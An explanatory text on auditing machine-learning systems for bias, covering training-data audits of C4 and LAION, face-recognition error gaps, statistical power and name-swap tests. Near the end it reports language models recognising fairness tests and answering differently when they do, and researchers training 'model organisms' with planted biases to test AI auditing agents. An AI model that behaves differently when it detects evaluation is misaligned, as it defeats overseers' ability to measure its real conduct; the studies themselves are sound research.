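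Arrest records can sustain an error in another way. Two districts might have equal amounts of crime, but police have always sent 60 of 100 patrols to the first and 40 to the second. If arrests rise in proportion to patrols, the first district will have 60% of them. A model that assigns next year's patrols according to arrests will repeat the 60–40 split, and each new year of data will seem to confirm it. If the police instead respond to the first district's higher count by sending it 70 patrols, its share of arrests will rise to 70% without any change in crime.

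In both of these cases the decision affects what people record, but a decision can also change what happens. Sampson describes a "character trap", in which people whom a risk assessment labels as likely criminals lose jobs or housing and so become more likely to offend. The prediction then looks correct in the next dataset, although it helped cause the outcome.

A medical prediction can help prevent the outcome it predicts. If a high score leads a doctor to prescribe statins and the patient then avoids a heart attack, the records will show a high-risk patient who stayed healthy. A model retrained on many such patients may underestimate the risk for people who go untreated, and a group with better access to treatment will look healthier than it would be without the drugs. An old model's apparent overprediction can be partly due to the treatment it prompted. To separate the effect of treatment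 from errors in the model, the developer needs to record which decisions the model influenced and what treatment followed, because outcomes alone aren't enough to determine why they changed.

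## Auditing text and image collections gathered from the web

Nobody has records for text and images copied from the web that match a lender's records of who applied and whether each applicant repaid. C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages that Google researchers built to train language models, includes little about each page beyond its address and text.

Several methods for auditing tables fail on text and images gathered from the web. To call a group underrepresented, an auditor needs a population to compare the data with, which for a general-purpose model could be all English speakers, all web users or everyone who might use the model. The data has no column for sex or ethnicity, so the auditor has to work out from words or pixels which groups a document or image describes. Text also has no single label. A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it,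 so every word serves as a label in turn, and an equal opportunity gap has no obvious meaning.

Many developers also keep their training data private, and public collections can lose data over time. LAION-400M pairs about 400 million captions with links to images on other people's websites. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a copy downloaded in September 2022, when about 9% of the original pairs were no longer available.

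### A working procedure

In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024) organise an audit of this kind around who appears in the data, what else the data contain, and how the two are associated. Checking every group against every type of content would produce too many results to read, so they advise starting with a broad question and narrowing it. An auditor might first ask how many images show people, and later whether captions mention crime more often when the person shown is black.

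A random sample of 1,000 documents is enough to estimate the share of documents with a common feature to within about 3 percentage points. But if one document in 1,000 mentions a group, the sample will contain about one such document. The auditor can instead search the whole collection for words associated with the group and sample from the results, although this misses documents that use other words.

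The next step is detection. In text, the auditor can count pronouns or terms such as "elderly". Díaz and colleagues found about 80 million male pronouns in C4 and just under 50 million female ones, but they couldn't count non-binary people because no reliable method separates the singular "they" from the plural. In images, a classifier predicts how a viewer would perceive each person, which may differ from how that person identifies.

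The auditor must measure the detector's own errors separately for each group, because small error rates can swamp a small group. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures of people show members of one group. A detector finds 80 of them and wrongly adds 1% of the other 9,900 pictures, which is 99 more. It reports 179 pictures, and most of them are mistakes. If the auditor has checked enough pictures by hand to know both error rates, the equation that recovered a repayment rate from an approval rate also works here:

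true share = (reported share − false positive rate)/(true positive rate − false positive rate) = (0.0179 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01) = 1%

This corrects the count but can't identify which pictures were misclassified, so the errors can still distort the next step, the search for associations. Girrbach and colleagues found that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of a person was hidden. If a detector labels anyone in a hard hat as a man, the auditor will overestimate the link between men and building sites in the pictures.

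The last step is to compare the collection before and after each filter. Developers discard most of what they copy from the web, and a filter that seems neutral may remove far more text about one group than about another.

### What C4's filters removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4's sources, its text and the pages its makers discarded. The makers started from the April 2019 snapshot published by Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies much of the web.

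Just over half of a sample of 175,000 pages came from servers in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03%. Server location is a rough guide to where a page comes from, since a Nigerian website may rent space on a server abroad. The largest source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of those texts were probably machine translations.

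One of C4's filters deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, which someone had compiled to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science or law. The filter was especially likely to delete pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In samples of 50 deleted pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

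To see which dialects of English the filter removed most often, the researchers used a model trained on 60 million tweets to assign each page to the dialect it most resembled. The filter removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4.

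African American English was already very scarce before the filter ran, so the filter was not the main reason for its tiny share. The published totals imply roughly 256,000 such pages after filtering, or 0.07% of 365 million. If the filter removed 42%, there were about 440,000 among the original 395 million, or 0.11%. The rest of the shortage could come from what Common Crawl copied, from C4's other filters, or from the dialect model, which was trained on tweets and may not recognise the same dialect on longer web pages.

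Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to filter web data, but C4, which had been filtered this way, stayed in use. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the training data of three later language models, LLaMA, RedPajama and OLMo, so the filter affected part of the text those models learned from.

### Languages in name only

C4 consisted mostly of English. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked whether multilingual datasets contained the languages they listed. Fifty-one volunteers read up to 100 randomly chosen lines from each of 205 single-language or translated collections in five large public datasets. They marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, not language at all or, for translations, mistranslated.

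Fifteen of the 205 samples contained no correct line, and 87 were less than half usable. Much of the text labelled Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. A sample of 100 lines is enough to find failures this large. If none of 100 random lines is correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of the collection is correct.

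These faults had gone unnoticed partly because of how developers average across languages. The table shows the share of correct lines in each dataset, first with every language counted equally and then with each language weighted by its amount of data.

| Dataset | Languages counted equally | Languages weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% |
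| OSCAR | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% |

English alone made up 43% of the sentences in OSCAR and 36% of those in mC4, so clean data in a few large languages obscured poor data in many others. Because the volunteers concentrated on the smallest languages, the first column probably understates the average quality across all the languages in each dataset.

Kreutzer and colleagues tried cleaning the worst parts of CCAligned with a stronger language detector. The median share of text in the right language rose from 14% to 44%, but the detector also threw away 77.5% of the good text. For Lingala and Oromo, this would have left too little to train a useful model.

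Developers have since built larger collections and checked them more carefully. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers more than a thousand languages. Its developers inspected the text for over 500 of the small ones and found that in many it came almost entirely from the Bible or Wikipedia. Such text is in the right language, but a model trained on little else sees few examples of how people speak or write to each other. For *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), native or fluent speakers checked documents in 22 languages. Its successor, *HPLT 3.0* (2025), describes assessing the quality of trillions of words in hundreds of languages as ultimately impossible.

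Recent audits examine single languages in more depth. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of text in Lombard, a language of northern Italy, cites two earlier checks that found only 12% and 12.8% of the Lombard data usable. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) has an AI agent audit the Slovak part of FineWeb2 and tries to make such checks repeatable by turning each fault into a test that runs again whenever someone rebuilds the collection. People who know the language still have to supply the tests.

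### Images and captions in LAION

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion image links that succeeded LAION-400M. Its English part, LAION-2B-en, has 2.3 billion. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane et al., 2023) used an automatic detector to compare rates of hateful, targeted and aggressive language in 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. The rate was higher in the larger collection, LAION-2B-en, and a follow-up paper, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), found that this held at every detection threshold.

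Models trained on the larger collection can be more biased too. Girrbach and colleagues cite further work by Birhane's team in which larger datasets amplified harmful stereotypes, such as labelling black and Latino men as "criminal". Comparing just two collections of different sizes can't separate the effect of size from that of content. *Into the LAIONs Den* suggests that the dataset's makers may have used lower-quality parts of Common Crawl to reach five billion pairs, in which case a carefully chosen collection of the same size might have done better.

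Those caption checks used samples, but Girrbach and colleagues labelled every detectable person in their copy of LAION-400M, making theirs one of the most thorough audits of a web collection so far. Software found nearly 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to classify. To build the classifiers, the researchers had three AI models label a sample of the pictures and generally kept only the pictures on which all three agreed.

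The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out pictures from that set, but only 90% to 95% on two outside datasets. Pictures that models agree on tend to be easy, so the higher figure is probably too optimistic. Race was harder to classify. When two people labelled 648 pictures, their kappa was 0.654, and the classifier's average kappa with them was 0.638. The classifier agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other, and their disagreement means that some of the pictures had no clear right answer.

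About 42% of the people detected appeared to be men and 35% women. White people were the largest group at 28%, four times as many as the next largest, and the classifier couldn't assign a race to more than half. To measure associations, the researchers took captions containing any of 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole collection:

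relative change = share among crime captions/share overall − 1

The change was +57% for men, +51% for black people, +206% for Middle Eastern people and −22% for white people. Middle Eastern people therefore appeared with crime words about three times as often as expected from their numbers. A caption with a crime word might describe a victim or a police officer rather than a criminal, but a model trained on the image-caption pairs will still learn the association.

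*Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) found a similar overall pattern in the larger collection, but also showed that demographic estimates depend heavily on the classifier. It ran two face classifiers over the same images, and one estimated that 57% to 61% of the faces were male while the other estimated over 70%. Both estimated that 50% to 60% were white, but one reported more Middle Eastern and fewer Asian people and the other reported the reverse. An auditor using only one classifier could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which minority was scarcer.

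LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 because a Stanford report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), had found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in it. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August after removing 2,236 links. Deleting links doesn't change models that have already learned from the images. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion remained easily available until the week of that release, when Runway ML took it down.

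Filtering out sexual content can also leave some groups underrepresented. Díaz and colleagues found that captions in LAION-400M containing words such as "lesbian" were often attached to sexual images. They warn that removing those images could delete nearly half of the uses of some identity terms in the collection, so a developer who filters them may need to add other pictures of the same groups.

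### Finding text that is out of date

Web collections mix text of many ages. Dodge and colleagues estimated the age of C4's pages from the date on which the Internet Archive first recorded each address. By this measure, 92% of the pages dated from the decade before the snapshot, and some were 10 to 20 years old. Developers usually state a *cutoff*, the latest date from which they collected training data. Cheng and colleagues distinguish this from a source's *effective cutoff*, the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge.

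Their method uses *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It is calculated from the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word):

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If a model gave every token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. Text that resembles the training data usually has lower perplexity than other text. Cheng and colleagues collected the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia pages as they stood each month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the opening of every version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and averaged the rest for each month. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff.

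For models trained on the Pile, which includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, the method gave an effective cutoff of March 2020. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. When the researchers searched the training data to explain the gap, they found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023, because recent Common Crawl snapshots contain many old copies of Wikipedia pages on other websites. Software meant to remove duplicates had missed copies that differed only slightly, such as in spacing or citation numbers.

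The method works without the training data, and for the three models tested it gave consistent results with as few as 100 pages. But it requires the probabilities that the model assigns to a text, which some companies don't provide. Auditors can instead ask the model about events whose dates are known. *LLMLagBench* (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and found that the model's reliable knowledge ended in September 2023, although OpenAI's stated cutoff was in mid-2024.

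An old effective cutoff doesn't prove bias. An auditor would have to repeat the test with sources that matter to particular groups, such as pages on disability benefits or immigration rules, and check whether the model's information on some of these topics is older than on others. The average for 5,000 popular Wikipedia pages could hide such a difference.

### Whether counts predict a model's behaviour

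Counting people and words is useful mainly if it helps predict what a model will do. Girrbach and colleagues tested whether it does, using 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women in the matching LAION-400M images, leaving out images that showed both sexes or neither. They also measured how strongly CLIP, a type of model that scores how well words fit a picture, associated the word with pictures of women rather than men.

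The two measures rose and fell together. A straight-line fit explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test images. The researchers also used Stable Diffusion to generate images of each kind of person, and the share of women in the training data explained 63% to 64% of the variation in the share of women in those images.

This is good evidence that counts predict which words a model will treat as male or female, but it doesn't establish how strong the bias will be. Suppose women appear in 30% of the training images for one job, 40% for another and 60% for a third, and a model draws women 10%, 30% and 70% of the time. A straight line fits those figures perfectly, even though the model has doubled each job's distance from 50%. The researchers also didn't retrain a model on balanced data, so their results don't establish that balancing the counts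 would remove 60% to 70% of the bias. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't white.

Dodge and colleagues tested a model trained first on the text collection C4 and then on question answering. Each of their 294,000 questions forced a choice between two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. "Jewish" was among the ethnicities the model favoured most, and "Arab" was among those it favoured least. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". This difference is in the same direction as the model's bias, but with only one pair of groups that would happen by chance half the time, and the researchers say they have not shown a causal link.

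Across 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues found that a translation model's performance on a language had a correlation of 0.44 with the quality of that language's data and 0.66 with the amount. Multiplying quality by amount, which estimates the number of good sentences, raised the correlation to 0.73. Sentence counts are therefore more informative when an auditor first checks the quality of the sentences.

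Other results are harder to predict from the data. *DataComp* (2023) trained image models on another large web collection. The models labelled faces as animals with a probability of at most 0.1% for any group, but one model misclassified 17% to 21% of black, East Asian and Southeast Asian men as women. A count showing more men than women in web images would not suggest this error.

Chat models add a further difficulty because developers train them again after pre-training to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Neither Girrbach's nor Dodge's team tested a model after that kind of training. Some evidence suggests that it can make what a model says differ from what it learned earlier. In *LLMLagBench*, GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before its reliable knowledge ended, and the paper suggests cautious instruction training as one possible reason. Developers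 might similarly train a model to avoid stating a stereotype that still affects its choices. A data audit can suggest which groups and topics to examine, but auditors also have to test the finished model, for instance by changing only the name in a request.

### What developers disclose

Most of these audits were possible because the data were public. For most leading commercial models, outsiders have to rely on what the developer publishes. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

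The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name large public datasets, describe the languages covered, give the latest date of collection and list the websites that supplied the most text or images, normally the top 10%. They must describe demographic characteristics only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. They don't have to give the exact mix of sources, and they can report size in very broad ranges, such as "1 billion to 10 trillion" tokens of text.

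*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries in this form. All three have since published them for at least some models. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one. It grades each summary on how complete, clear and usable the information is.

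| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The grades reflect AIAL's own method, which pays particular attention to copyright holders, but some of the gaps matter just as much for bias. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version, so an auditor couldn't retrieve the same pages. None of the developers assessed by then had listed the websites they crawled themselves.

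Even a complete summary would leave out much of what an auditor needs. It could show that a model was trained on a particular Common Crawl snapshot, but the template doesn't require the developer to report how many pages in each language or dialect remained after filtering. Dodge and colleagues could calculate that C4's word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English only because they had versions of the collection with and without that filter.

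## Testing a trained model group by group

In a disaggregated evaluation, an auditor runs the finished model on people whose outcomes are already on record. The auditor should choose the groups, the measure, the threshold and the test set before seeing any results, because otherwise they could easily settle on whichever comparison looks best. Some groups may be set by law, and others depend on the task, such as skin tones for a camera or accents for speech recognition. The measure depends on which errors do harm. The threshold should be the one in actual use, since two groups can have equal error rates at a cutoff of 0.5 and very different ones at 0.6. The test set needs enough people from each group, with equally reliable labels and similar recording conditions. If most of the dark-skinned patients come from a clinic with a poor camera, the results will reflect the camera's quality as well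 as the model's.

The last step is to report how uncertain the result is. In the lender's invented file, the true positive rates were 83% for group A's 420 repayers and 67% for group B's 90. A different sample of repayers would have given slightly different rates. The *standard error* measures how much the gap would vary by chance:

standard error = √[*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)/*n*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)/*n*<sub>B</sub>]

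Here *p* is a group's true positive rate and *n* is its number of repayers. The standard error is 5.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the observed gap of 17 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 to 27 points. The lender can be fairly sure that a gap exists, but cannot tell whether it is modest or very large. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from group B's 90 repayers, so testing more people from group A would hardly narrow the interval.

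### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made this kind of test widely known with *Gender Shades* (2018). They examined products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. Most people in the existing test sets had light skin, so the researchers built their own set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

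Microsoft's product misclassified 6.3% of the portraits. Its error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for people with darker skin, but 20.8% for women with darker skin. These women made up 21% of the portraits and about 70% of the mistakes. An auditor who had checked sex and skin tone separately would have found no error rate above 12.9%.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, after the companies had seen the first results, and added two companies that the original study had not named. They published the new results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

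| Company | Error for lighter-skinned men, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the original study improved, and the two companies added in the second audit did worse than any of them. This suggests that publicity prompted the improvements, although five companies are too few to rule out other explanations. Both audits used the same formal portraits, so the gains may have been smaller on everyday photographs.

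### Face recognition today

Gender Shades tested *face analysis*, in which software estimates something about a person. Age estimation is also face analysis, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that gaps between groups are shrinking among the newest algorithms. *Face recognition* compares faces to establish identity. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can miss a true match or report a false one.

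The main public tests of face recognition come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2019 it found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates often differed by less than a factor of three.

Accuracy has since become very high, but gaps between groups remain. Grother (2026), a NIST researcher, says in his talk *Face Recognition* that a search with a recent leading algorithm will find anyone in the database, with exceptions such as twins, if the photographs are reasonably good, unaltered and not too far apart in time. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes more false matches for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and very young, with exceptions. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic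 disparities*, reports that differences between groups remained in the September 2026 results.

In *FRTE Demographics*, NIST measures false matches by comparing good-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It uses a threshold that gives 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. At that threshold, one algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

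These differences occur even with high-quality images, so better photographs would not remove them. NIST attributes them to training data that lack diversity and to developers not training their algorithms to equalise false match rates. Misses depend more on photography, since poor lighting, for example, can underexpose dark skin.

Small false match rates matter in a search because the software compares one face with every face in the database. In an example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software falsely matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the database then has about an 18% chance of producing a false match, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though the database holds four times as many men.

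The gap between groups also depends on the algorithm. In NIST's search tests, one algorithm produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Part of that gap arose because the test database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. With another algorithm tested on the same database, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

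Police often search without a threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces. If the person isn't in the database, all of these faces are wrong, and the officers reviewing them must reject every one to avoid a mistake. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) reports that a police inspectorate found the algorithm in use was more likely to wrongly flag ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know they needed further evidence before acting on a match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken matches, as of March 2026.

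### A test set made for auditing

Xiang and colleagues presented Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature* in 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants were paid, gave consent and can withdraw it later. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and the dataset also records details such as pose, lighting and hairstyle. Most image collections, by contrast, come from the web without the consent of the people shown, and use a classifier's guesses instead of people's own descriptions.

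Detailed labels in a test set can help an auditor find out why a model fails. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers traced this partly to the greater variety of those people's hairstyles. With labels only for sex, they could have measured the gap but not linked it to hairstyles.

FHIBE is still too small for many comparisons. It averages 24 people per country or territory, and five photographs of one person provide less information than photographs of five people. The test set will change if participants withdraw, so an auditor should record which version they used.

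### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a model really finds 85% of the positive cases in one group and 75% in another. A small test could easily miss this gap. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test will detect a real gap of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when no gap exists. The number of positive cases needed in each group is approximately:

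*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)]/(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For true positive rates of 85% and 75%, *n* = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875)/0.01, or about 247. Only positive cases count towards a true positive rate, so the auditor must test many more than 247 people.

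| True positive rates | Positive cases per group | Members per group if 30% are positive | Members per group if 3% are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 65% | 70 | 230 | 2,300 |
| 85% and 75% | 247 | 820 | 8,200 |
| 85% and 80% | 900 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Extra data about a large group can't fully make up for a shortage in a small one. Even with unlimited records from the group with the 85% rate, the auditor would need about 147 positive cases from the other group.

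### Intersections and repeated comparisons

The results for darker-skinned women in Gender Shades show why auditors examine combinations of attributes. A gap between two groups can even reverse within a subgroup. Grother reports that face search generally finds men more easily than women, but not among teenagers. When an algorithm searched for people ten years after they were photographed in their early teens, it missed 22.3% of the males and 15.5% of the females.

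Each added attribute makes the groups smaller. Splitting a test set of 5,000 people by two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands gives 40 combinations, with an average of 125 people in each. If 30% are positive, each combination has about 38 positive cases, and the statistical power to distinguish a sensitivity of 85% from one of 75% is only about 19%. Having 820 people in every combination would require 32,800 people, and more if the combinations differed in size.

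Repeated comparisons also produce false alarms. If a model treats everyone equally and an auditor makes 40 independent comparisons at the 5% level, about two will look significant by chance, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it raises the number of positive cases needed per group from 247 to about 520. The less strict *Benjamini–Hochberg* method limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an auditor reports, which suits a broad search whose results someone will check again.

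An auditor can keep more statistical power by naming a few important comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploratory. Omitting small groups from the report would be a mistake, because readers would not know that the model's performance for those groups is uncertain.

### What to call an inconclusive result

Suppose a model finds 42 of 50 positive cases in one group and 39 of 50 in another. The gap is 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −9 to 21. The accurate label for this result is "inconclusive", because the data are consistent with a gap of 20 points. If an auditor wrote "no significant bias found" instead, many readers would take it to mean that the model is fair.

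To conclude that any gap is small, the auditor needs an *equivalence test*. They first state the largest gap they would tolerate, say 5 percentage points. If the whole confidence interval lies between −5 and 5, they can report that any gap is probably within the limit. This takes a lot of data. Even if both groups' observed rates were exactly 80%, the auditor would need about 490 positive cases per group for a 95% interval that narrow.

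A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With millions of records, an auditor could detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. The tolerance set in advance helps here too, because the auditor can use it to decide whether a detected gap is large enough to act on.

### Searching for groups that nobody named

A model can pass every planned comparison and still fail a group the auditor did not think of. Kearns, Neel and colleagues call one version of this problem *fairness gerrymandering* in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). For example, a lender might have 400 applicants, with 100 men and 100 women in each of two ethnic groups, A and B. If it approves all the men in A and all the women in B and rejects everyone else, the approval rate is 50% for men, women, group A and group B, but zero for women in A and men in B.

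As with coverage checks, there are soon too many combinations to check one by one, so Kearns and colleagues treat the search as a prediction problem. The auditor trains a second model to find a simple rule that picks out people whom the first model treats differently from everyone else. They prove that this search is as hard as a well-known learning problem that has no efficient solution in the worst case, even for simple rules. In practice, auditors can use standard learning algorithms, which often find unfairly treated groups, but they can't be sure that none remain.

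Chance alone can make a tiny group look badly treated, so the method multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. A gap of 20 percentage points for 1% of people counts the same as a gap of one point for 20% of people. This weighting makes the estimates reliable, but a small group can be treated very unfairly while its weighted gap stays below the limit.

*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to scores. It requires predicted probabilities to be right on average within every sufficiently large group that a chosen set of rules can define, even when the groups overlap. An algorithm looks for a group and a range of scores where the predictions are wrong, such as young renters who score around 0.3 but repay 45% of the time. It corrects those scores and searches again until it finds no error above a set tolerance. The guarantee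 doesn't cover groups that the rules can't describe, and the search has the same worst-case difficulty.

Images and text have no columns from which to build such rules. *Slice discovery* methods instead convert each example into a list of numbers that represents its content, then look for clusters of similar examples on which the model often fails. A person or another model then works out what the examples have in common. They might all be photographs taken at night. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues tested a method called *Domino* (2022) on 1,235 cases in which they knew which group a model failed on. It found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no failing groups.

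The worst result found in any search also looks worse than it really is. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% for every group, and an auditor checks 1,000 groups with 50 positive cases each. The worst group will probably have an observed rate of around 60% by chance. To avoid reporting chance differences, the auditor can search for suspect groups in one half of the test set and measure them again on the other half.

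### Changing only the name

An auditor testing a language model that screens job applications may have no past decisions to use as correct answers. The auditor can instead submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's name or a stated attribute, and compare the results. Economists developed this method to test human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically black names.

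Some tests of language models have found penalties for minority applicants, while others have found favouritism. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined whether the form of the question could explain the difference. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 applications in each area with 40 names, five for each sex in each of four ethnic groups, and sent 40,726 prompts to five models. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in groups of four.

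None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In hiring, applications with black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. That difference would have been significant if tested alone, but about two of 36 comparisons would be significant by chance. The gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points.

The researchers also checked what their test could have missed. They recovered 0.48 of a disparity of 0.50 planted in the triage rankings, but could not distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. With extra data, they ruled out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the biggest one in the charity study. They could not rule it out in lending or triage, so those results are inconclusive.

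The test's design also affected the results. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least about as large as any effect of ethnicity. When the researchers showed a model identical applications side by side under different names, it always declared a tie. It also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby. The models described such a request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when asked its purpose. These comparisons therefore provide little evidence of how a model would treat real applicants, whose applications all differ.

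To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran varied the quality of the applications and balanced them so that each ethnic group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models then mentioned without being asked that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. The balance is essential, as a side experiment with reworded instructions showed. In that experiment, black applicants at first seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but their names had appeared on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01 points.

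A common objection to name-swapping tests is that names also signal social class. If a name is more common in poorer families and a model marks down applications with that name, the model may be responding to class, ethnicity or both. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. The objection is strongest against claims about why a gap exists. Applicants with that name lose out whatever the cause, so an employer would still have reason to act. To separate the causes, an auditor could choose names that people associate with similar levels of education, or vary the applicant's address independently of the name.

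Names are also a weak signal, and a model that treats names equally may still respond to dialect or an explicit statement of ethnicity. In medicine, a patient's age or sex can be a good reason to change the diagnosis or treatment, so an auditor who changes an explicit attribute needs cases in which clinicians agree that it should make no difference.

### Testing the auditors on a known bias

Planting a disparity shows whether a statistical test can detect it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted biases to test AI agents that audit other models. They trained copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions. Some copies tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some to choose low doses for Asian patients. The training also included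 cases without the relevant attribute, so that the copies would answer those normally.

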